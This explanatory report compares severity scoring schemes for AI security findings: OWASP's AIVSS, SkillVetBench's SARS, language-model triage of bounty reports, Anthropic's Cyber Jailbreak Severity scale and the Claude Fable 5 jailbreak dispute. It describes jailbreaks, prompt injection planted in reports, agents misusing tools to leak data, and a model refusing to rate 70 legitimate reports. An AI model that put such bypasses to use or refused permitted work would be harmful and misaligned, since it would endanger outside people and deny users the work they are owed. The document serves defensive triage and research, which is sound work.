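AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities can make a technical flaw more dangerous. In OWASP's example, a database query flaw in a passive reporting tool exposes the data, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

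The analyst scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows OWASP's scores for its tool-misuse example, in which an attacker gives instructions to a publicly accessible agent and the agent uses internal code tools to infect a company's systems.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Tool-misuse example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
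| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Text prompts directly drive tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Broad information about its surroundings drives decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very variably, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | 1 |
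| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code | 0.5 |

The sum is 9. A threat multiplier reflects how far exploitation has progressed. It is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the amount added to CVSS, is:

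AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The tool-misuse example has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective mitigation. Its AARS is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, and adding this to 9.4 gives 9.92, which rounds to 9.9. AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 score, so EchoLeak's 9.3, which is not a version 4.0 score, is not a valid input to this formula.

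The example also shows that an expert group can easily misapply CVSS. OWASP marks user interaction as active, although its scenario describes no victim who has to act. In another example, it justifies the same rating by saying that the attacker must engage in a dialogue, but the metric concerns people other than the attacker. If user interaction were set to none, the tool-misuse vector would score 10.0, the maximum, and AIVSS could not raise it.

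### Testing the AIVSS formula

If an agent has a factor sum of 8, the threat multiplier is 0.97, and there is no effective mitigation, the formula reduces to 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS.

| CVSS | AARS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7.76 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 6.21 | 8.2 |
| 5.4 | 3.57 | 9.0 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 9.8 |

A jailbreak that CVSS scores at 0.0 becomes High under AIVSS, because OWASP's procedure makes no exception for findings without any impact. Anything that CVSS scores at 5.4 or higher becomes Critical. Findings with the same factors and multiplier keep their CVSS order, but the difference between any two scores shrinks by more than three quarters.

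AIVSS can reorder findings when the factor sums differ, which OWASP presents as a strength. A flaw scoring 2 in this agent would outrank a flaw scoring 8 in a product with none of the ten traits. That makes sense if the minor flaw lets an attacker use the agent's tools, but not if the flaw is unrelated to them.

The guidance is unclear on whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. OWASP asks analysts to assess the system, but it calls the result specific to the vulnerability, and its examples give some factors no points because they are irrelevant to the scenario. Suppose the mail assistant's factors add up to 6, but only 1.5 of those points, for unpredictable answers and incomplete logs, are relevant to finding A. With a CVSS score of 0, the finding gets 5.8 if the analyst scores the whole assistant and 1.5 if the analyst counts only the relevant factors. Counting only the relevant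 factors is better, because otherwise every report about a powerful agent starts with a high score.

AIVSS also counts some facts twice. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's ability to run code and its connection to internal tools justify high CVSS impacts, and its access to those tools is then scored again as a full point under "Tools". This adds little to a score of 9.4 but could add several points to a lower one. In the example of missing logs, opacity is both the flaw and a reason to increase its severity. AIVSS raises that finding's CVSS score from 5.3 to 8.3.

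OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High, so for most of these examples AIVSS mainly removes distinctions that CVSS made. Only one pair changes places, despite the claim that AIVSS can significantly reshuffle findings. Cascading failures rise from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtake identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3.

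The mitigation factor lowers scores. Strong mitigation takes the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its original CVSS score, although OWASP describes that score as a floor. No finding with strong mitigation can exceed 6.7, and none with partial mitigation can exceed 8.3, so a single judgement about mitigation can keep any flaw out of the Critical band. Analysts should not count a safeguard as mitigation if the reported attack defeated it.

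### OWASP's caveats and advice

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. A higher score indicates a worse finding, but equal distances between scores don't represent equal differences in harm, so averaging them makes no sense. OWASP also tells analysts to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 should get the same priority, while 6.8 and 7.2 differ meaningfully because a band boundary separates them. This is sensible advice about false precision, but it leaves seven of the ten worked examples tied. It also makes small disagreements near a boundary very important, since changing one factor by half a point can move a finding into another band.

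OWASP chose the provisional mitigation floor of 0.67 by consensus and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work. Because the current number isn't based on such data, a company shouldn't use it to justify postponing a fix.

When most of the AIVSS score comes from the agent's traits, OWASP also advises the team to constrain the agent by reducing its autonomy, restricting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. In its example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals over a long conversation. The flaw scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS, with a factor sum of 6.5. Lowering the factor sum to 3 would reduce the AIVSS score to 4.4.

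Limiting an agent's tools and permissions is good advice, because it also protects against attacks that nobody has reported yet. But the AIVSS formula exaggerates the case for it. If engineers removed the flaw and the CVSS score fell to 0, the AIVSS score would still be 6.3. A flaw that no longer exists has no severity, so the 6.3 describes the agent. AIVSS is therefore more useful for choosing which agents to redesign than which report to handle first.

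### Comparing CVSS with a rating for agent skills

One study has compared CVSS with a rating designed for agents across a large number of products. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, examined agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent written instructions and often scripts to run. A language model read each skill and assigned a CVSS 4.0 vector and a Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS). SARS rates five properties from 0 to 3:

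SARS = (2 × instruction risk + 1.5 × data sensitivity + 1.5 × irreversibility + 2 × reach + 2 × chaining) ÷ 2.7

Instruction risk is how easily outside text can redirect the skill, reach is how many people or systems it can harm, and chaining is how much more dangerous it becomes alongside other skills. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 10.

The researchers used 78 skills known to be malicious and 22 harmless ones. Their paper reports the average CVSS score and the five average SARS ratings for each type of problem. Putting those ratings into the formula gives the SARS column below.

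| Main problem | Average CVSS | Average SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 | 6.6 |
| Command injection | 4.16 | 6.3 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 | 6.2 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 | 5.7 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 | 5.2 |
| Supply chain | 2.30 | 5.1 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 | 5.1 |
| None | 0.00 | 1.7 |

CVSS and SARS rank the types of malicious skill in almost the same order. Only the bottom two types change places, by about 0.02 points, so a team that worked through the list from the top would do nearly the same thing with either score. The severity levels do differ, and Hossain and colleagues emphasise that malicious skills involving data exposure and supply chains look minor under CVSS but dangerous under SARS. SARS therefore mainly helps a team that ignores everything below Medium, and that team could also lower its CVSS threshold.

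In the study's larger set of 1,299 evaluations of skills from a public marketplace, as of 24 May 2026, CVSS rated 164 High or Critical and SARS rated only 48 that highly, so CVSS doesn't consistently underrate agents. CVSS gave its maximum of 10.0 to a skill that controls a Windows desktop, which SARS scored 8.0. The vector for that skill listed exploitation as confirmed, although the system only reads files and never runs them. Being able to click any button makes a skill powerful, but that ability is not in itself a vulnerability.

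The two ratings also aren't independent, because the same model assigned both in one pass. The instructions fixed the CVSS attack vector as "network" and the complexity as "low" for every skill. The study doesn't measure which score better predicts actual harm. It reports no false alarms among the 22 harmless skills, but its reported precision of 0.96 would mean about three.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of score. On the 100 labelled skills, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% across four models. Even the researchers misapplied their own scale in a worked example. They gave 1 point for reach to a skill that deletes messages in the user's own mailbox, but their definitions give 0 when only that user's resources are at risk. Correcting this lowers the score from 7.2 to 6.5 and the rating from High to Medium.

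### How language models misjudge bounty reports

Many companies would like a model to score incoming reports. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 public reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the researcher had agreed on a CVSS version 3 vector for each report. The models rated the reports with and without a worked example and step-by-step instructions. Most of the flaws were conventional, and the most common was cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code.

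At best, 49.58% of reports received the correct severity band. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.17%. Extra training on about 4,000 other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers used the test reports to choose that configuration, so this figure is probably too high.

The models tended to score reports too high. Depending on the model and prompt, they scored 45.4% to 91.0% of reports too high and 7.2% to 47.9% too low. These ranges imply that the least biased configuration split its errors almost evenly between the two directions, but most did not. Up to 41.6% of ratings were off by at least two severity bands. No model given a worked example correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

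To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined four reports in detail and identified three misreadings:

- Models treat possible consequences as demonstrated ones. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned that this might allow further attacks. The agreed vector had no confidentiality loss, but every model that gave a usable rating made it High.
- Models confuse large damage with changed scope. All eight gave the wrong answer on the Microsoft Word example from the CVSS specification.
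- Models fill gaps with the worst case. Reports often leave out how a product is configured or who can reach the faulty part, and the models assume the answer that raises the score.

These explanations are plausible, but four reports can't show how often each misreading occurs. There is some indirect support in the results by flaw type, where models did worst on unrestricted file uploads, whose severity depends on what the server does with the file. Prompt injection should be at least as hard for them, because its severity depends on an agent's tools and permissions, which an outside researcher may not know.

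The tested models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind those available in late 2026, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on only four reports. Its arithmetic was correct on all four, but it scored one too high. That report showed that someone could change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus 5.5 scored it 6.1 on the reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the report never claimed. When the same information was presented with the researcher's claims separated from the demonstrated effect, the score fell to 4.2.

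The score of 6.1 may not have been wrong, since the agreed Huntr score for this report was 8.1 and NVD gave it 3.5. The two official scores differed for three of the four reports. Some of the models' errors across the 240 reports may therefore be reasonable disagreements, and a model trained to match Huntr's scores would also learn any exaggeration in them.

### What this means for automated triage

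A model that rates too many findings High wastes time and can delay urgent fixes. If it rates both a cache that mixes up customers and a leaked system prompt High, the urgent cache report can end up waiting behind the minor prompt leak. Researchers also have a reason to write alarming impact sections, because rewards usually rise with severity. A hostile report could contain instructions aimed at the model that rates it, a risk that Hossain and colleagues acknowledge for their own system.

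Low ratings are no safer to act on automatically. In the tests with a worked example, each model rated at most ten reports Low and got at most one of those ratings right. Models of this kind are therefore too unreliable to automatically close the reports they rate Low.

Arithmetic is the safest task to automate. A model can propose a value for each CVSS metric and quote the sentence that supports it, and ordinary software can then calculate the score. Feng and colleagues also recommend a report form with separate fields for the demonstrated effect, the claimed consequences, the conditions an attack needs and what remains unknown. For a language model product, the form should also record whose permissions the assistant used, which tools it could call and whether the victim had to approve anything. The operator can fill in most of this from its own records, which is more reliable than having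 a model guess.

Scoring forms can also produce scores that are too low. In one of the four trials, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 model scored the flaw 4.0 because the demonstration had only created a file, although the attacker might also have been able to overwrite existing files.

Feng and colleagues would have a person review a High or Critical rating if it depends on a chain of further steps, a change of scope or missing information. Many serious findings about agents meet at least one of these conditions, so automated scoring will save less work for agents than for ordinary software. Vendors that can't share unpatched flaws with an outside AI company may have to use small models on their own servers. One such model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, refused to rate 70 of the 240 reports when given only a basic prompt. A person should review any report the model refuses to rate, because a refusal is not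 evidence of how severe the flaw is.

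## When a single-user bypass is urgent

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI give no severity rating to Finding C, the universal jailbreak that unlocks expert help with cyberattacks, and CVSS can score it 0.0. These schemes mainly measure harm inside the product, but C endangers people outside it, such as patients at a hospital whose network someone attacks with the assistant's help.

A jailbreak whose effect stays in the user's own session is a low priority only if the output is also harmless when the user acts on it elsewhere. Most jailbreaks meet this condition because they produce things like insults or encyclopedia facts, which do no more damage outside the session than inside it. Those whose output is harmful outside the session can be as urgent as a leak of customer data.

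Attackers already use language models to prepare and carry out attacks. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (560) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. The figures don't show how many of these users needed a jailbreak. Some probably didn't, since a model can't always identify the purpose of a request.

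Biological harm is harder to document. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous but could also lead to vaccines. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, government AI institutes, and developers in reports on their own models, now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

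### What makes a jailbreak serious

A jailbreak is serious if it gives an attacker help that isn't otherwise available, works for many tasks, takes little effort to reuse and is easy to obtain. The first condition matters most, because blocking a jailbreak doesn't protect anyone if a search engine or an unrestricted tool offers the same help. The other conditions determine how many people can use that help in an attack, and how soon.

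The breadth of a bypass matters because a dangerous project usually has many steps, and someone who gets one answer about making a weapon still lacks the others. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores the same four conditions to rate jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. The table combines the draft with a shorter version in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

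| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
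| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of cyberattacks, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces many answers, only a few of which work, gets a lower score for capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick out the ones that work.

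The analyst then works out a level:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the finding CJS-0 (informational).
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level, from CJS-1 (low) through CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the scores understate the real risk. Nobody may lower it.

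Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. It gives three possible reasons for raising a jailbreak's level: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, nobody can fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

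The scale measures what an attacker gains, not whether a safeguard failed. Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Someone who bypasses a filter may therefore get help only with a harmless request, which Anthropic would have liked to give anyway. This is still a real bypass, and the filter may need work, but it does no harm.

### The same output in 2021 and now

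Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. If this happens in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The attacker gains a great deal, so the analyst scores the other axes and arrives at a level above CJS-0. If it happens today, every scanner already detects the flaw, so the same output gives the attacker no capability gain. Scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

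The 2021 Log4Shell case also shows why an analyst may need to raise a finding's severity level. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which lowers its total. But Log4Shell alone could have endangered a huge number of servers, and Anthropic gives a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that could justify a higher level.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the analyst compared the output with. Ratings will usually fall as public tools improve, but they can rise if an operator switches to a stronger model and an old jailbreak still works, because the jailbreak may then give an attacker much more than before.

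### CNAS's four axes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar assessment in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared. The paper is addressed to the US government and covers every kind of dangerous content.

| CNAS axis | What it asks | Nearest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Does the jailbreak work for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains? | Breadth, but only among cyber tasks |
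| Depth | Does it work for a single answer, a longer conversation, or an agent's extended work? | None; ease of weaponisation overlaps |
| Unlocks | How dangerous is the content, and could people get it elsewhere? | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability |

The most useful addition is an axis for depth, meaning how much harmful work a jailbreak gets from the model. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden paragraph is less dangerous than one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours. Anthropic's scale would probably capture some of this difference under ease of weaponisation, because the attacker has less to do when the agent does more, but a separate axis makes it easier to see and test.

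Neither scheme includes much about the product in which the jailbreak works. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to live systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is the same. A triager therefore has to combine the jailbreak's rating with an analysis of the agent's tools and permissions.

CNAS asks the government to match its response to the assessment, but offers no numbers or levels. The responses range from patching one jailbreak to checking users' identities or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. CNAS also suggests helping likely targets defend themselves, which a company would overlook if it repaired only its own model.

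### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, a widely used model, went offline in June 2026 because of a dispute over one jailbreak. Anthropic had just released it as a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is highly capable at cyber work. Within days, according to CNAS, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

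Resilient Cyber recounts that the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The Commerce Department's directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the US government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

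Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June. Anthropic announced its return on 30 June, and it was available worldwide again by 4 July. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* puts the outage at three weeks. Quartz reports that Anthropic promised to give selected government partners more early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

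Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. This description covers the reporter's reliability, but not what the jailbreak unlocked, how many tasks it worked on or who else could use it.

Anthropic later tested the reported behaviour on less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It said that these models could find and exploit the same vulnerabilities, and that the report concerned a borderline case of routine defensive work. If so, there was no capability gain and the finding would be rated CJS-0. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor "at most" but admits it knows very little about the details.

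Anthropic's comparison is good evidence because anyone with the original report could repeat it, and it addresses the most important condition. But it covers only the tasks in that report. If the same technique had also worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, an attacker would have gained something that Haiku 4.5 couldn't provide. Anthropic's word "narrow" implies that the technique would not have worked on those tasks, which is the claim outsiders most need to check.

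Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, independently verified this. The filter's effectiveness doesn't show how dangerous the original flaw was, and the government allowed Fable 5 to return without settling the dispute over its severity.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology

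OpenAI's public programmes exclude jailbreaks, but the company has offered rewards for some in private campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) ran from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop application. Participants had to find one prompt that, in an empty chat, made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. OpenAI invited vetted specialists, considered other applicants and required all participants to keep their prompts and results confidential.

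OpenAI placed a high value on breadth in an earlier campaign, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Both results would give an attacker the same ten answers, but a single prompt that works on all ten is more likely to work on other questions.

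Anthropic has run similar contests, and at one point offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had new filters, in an eight-level challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model, and that four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems, partly to test whether its monitoring would detect them.

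Organizations define "universal" differently. Anthropic's description of the most worrying jailbreaks requires answers to a majority of the questions in a domain, the research nonprofit FAR.AI requires more than three quarters, and OpenAI's top prize requires all of them. On a five-question test, a jailbreak would have to get three, four or five answers, depending on the definition. A report should give the number of requests tried and the number that succeeded, so that readers don't have to rely on the label.

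Microsoft will look at a report about weapons content even if the jailbreak isn't universal, as long as the information isn't readily available to the public. Checking public availability is a simple version of the capability gain test, and it is less precise in biology than in cybersecurity. Even when every fact in an answer is public, the way the answer selects and orders those facts and corrects mistakes may not be, so a reviewer needs enough expertise to judge the answer as a whole.

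### Adding up the scores

CJS adds scores that aren't obviously in the same unit. If the axes use whole points, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. Few security teams would treat them alike, since the first gives an attacker a severe new capability but is narrow, laborious and hard to find, while the second offers a slight improvement on every axis.

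Adding the axis scores is reasonable because Anthropic describes its levels as roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. Multiplying makes sense because twice as many capable attackers with twice as many usable tasks could do about four times the damage. But this only works if one point means the same increase on every axis, and Anthropic offers no measurements to show that it does.

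Stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero causes a bigger practical problem, because a small disagreement about that first axis can move a finding by several levels. A jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and public gets CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0. If an analyst scores the gain at 1 instead, the points for breadth, ease and discoverability all count, and nobody may lower the result.

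A later proposal deals with this better. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0 of a rating framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It scores four very similar components from 0 to 3, but the capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The ceiling should keep a jailbreak that adds little capability from being rated critical merely because the technique is well known. The Forum says that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that companies should handle such cases under their ordinary policies. The Forum advised against relying on the framework while it collected comments, due by 21 December 2026.

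### Who does the grading

Anthropic wrote the CJS scale just after the government shut down its product over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The comparison with weaker models that supported Anthropic's case is now the first step in the scale. Log4Shell shows why it belongs there, but a company in Anthropic's position would lose a great deal of money by rating its own jailbreak too high.

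A team that chooses its own baseline and has no outside reviewer can make almost any capability gain look small by comparing the output with a sufficiently powerful tool. Company safety rules in general have this weakness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of the large developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

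CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Resilient Cyber prefers that an independent standards group maintain the severity scale and considers OWASP's AIVSS project the most natural choice. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral. AIVSS also seems a poor fit because it has no step for assessing what an attacker gains over existing tools.

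The Fable 5 episode showed that government assessment also has risks. Officials acted within days, and their public description of the jailbreak was too vague for anyone else to judge it. The most useful safeguard is for the developer to record the baseline, tasks and outputs, and for someone it doesn't employ to repeat the comparison. CAISI had enough access to verify Anthropic's repair, so it could presumably also have checked the capability gain.

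Outside researchers could do some of this work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they find. This also affects severity, because CJS gives its lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and a researcher with nowhere to report is more likely to publish. Anthropic had opened a reporting programme on HackerOne about a month before the article appeared, but it covered only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

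### Measuring what an attacker gains

Capability gain is the most important axis and the hardest to measure. To measure it directly, researchers would give one group of attackers the jailbroken model and another group only existing tools, then compare how far each got. Nobody can run that experiment with real targets or pathogens. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, so their scores are incomplete measures of risk.

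Developers are less sure of their judgements about model capabilities than they used to be. WHDH reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company no longer gives that assurance for its current models. If a developer can't rule out a capability gain, a triager shouldn't score the gain as zero just because nobody has demonstrated it.

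The baseline can also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. In a harder internal test, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 6% for Mythos, while two other popular open models scored zero. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3.

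A jailbreak that made Fable 5 write such attacks would thus have helped an attacker more before GLM-5.3 appeared than after. Its severity falls, even though the world has become more dangerous, because repairing Fable 5 would now prevent less harm. The reduction should be limited, though, because running GLM-5.3 at a workable level takes an enormous amount of computing power. A tool that few attackers can afford to run should count for less in the baseline than one that works on a laptop.

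Other companies' jailbroken models are a harder case. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports tests of four models, each with 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the first jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and would have cost more than $14,200 for the other two.

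A fair baseline for rating a jailbreak should include what tools do openly, but exclude what other products do only after someone has broken their safeguards. FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. A developer could use this to argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because Grok will give the same answers for $58. If every developer argued this way, all of them could rate their jailbreaks CJS-0 and none would fix them.

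The same tests show that at least one axis, discoverability, is easy to measure. The effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better guide to it than an analyst's impression, provided that the report identifies who was looking. FAR.AI used basic attacks, and more skilled testers can do better. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and that it jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single answers and within days for longer agent work. Resilient Cyber mentions a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof does not establish that an attacker has the resources to find a prompt that works.

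### Many narrow bypasses

A narrow jailbreak usually gets a low severity score, but an attacker can collect several. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, even the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. An attacker with a separate bypass for each step could complete the same attack as one with a universal jailbreak, though it would take longer and fixing one bypass might interrupt the whole attack.

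Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 5.7% for chemical misuse with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 69% for Neon and 25% for Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account before the twentieth. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

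A hundred trivial jailbreaks don't add up to a serious one if each produces only what a search engine would. Jailbreaks matter more as a group when their outputs combine into something that isn't otherwise available, or when many of them defeat the same safeguard. In either case, a triager should rate the group as one finding and score its breadth across all the tasks it unlocks. Anthropic's rule about jailbreaks that combine with other open findings allows this, but it works only if somebody keeps the low-rated reports and compares them.

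### Findings A and C

Finding A is not urgent, and would not be even if the technique were public and worked every time. In one version of A, the model produces crude language, which is outside the scope of CJS and gives an attacker nothing. In the other, it gives an explanation that any web search turns up, so the capability gain is zero.

Before closing the report, the triager should still check whether the technique also works on more serious requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. The person who found A may have asked only for something rude because that was the safest demonstration. An authorised tester can try the technique on a small set of more serious requests. If it works on them, the report describes finding C.

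Finding C is an urgent single-user finding. It works on many forbidden requests, so its breadth is high. It also produces expert-level help, so its capability gain is high if public tools can't do the same. A security specialist has to check this by examining the outputs and giving the same tasks to public tools. If the mail assistant's operator has no such specialist, it should send the report to the model's developer immediately. C should stay urgent until the comparison is finished, because mistakenly scoring its capability gain as zero would leave strangers exposed.

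The exact CJS level depends on facts the report has to supply, such as how many attempts the technique needs, how much skill it takes and who already knows it. If the prompt is public and works at once, C matches Anthropic's example of a CJS-4. If a trusted researcher found it after months of work and has told nobody else, the level may be lower and the operator has more time. Both can change within hours if somebody posts the prompt online, so the discoverability score needs rechecking while the finding is open.

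## Reproducing, fixing and retesting a finding

The number of attempts a technique needs matters for every finding about a language model, not only jailbreaks like finding C. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same email might empty a victim's mailbox once and do nothing the next nine times. A screenshot of the success wouldn't show the nine failures. A reviewer's failure to repeat the behaviour also proves little. OpenAI's first reviewer closed Uzonyi's report of leaked health data as not reproducible, but the company later validated an underlying issue.

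A screenshot can also mislead about the one answer it shows. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a random sample of answers that a panel of AI judges had unanimously rated harmful. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or educational remarks and then supplied the forbidden content, so anyone who saw only the first few lines would have thought the safeguard had worked.

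### What a usable report records

- Model version. The name on the screen may not be enough. Anthropic explains that when a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead.
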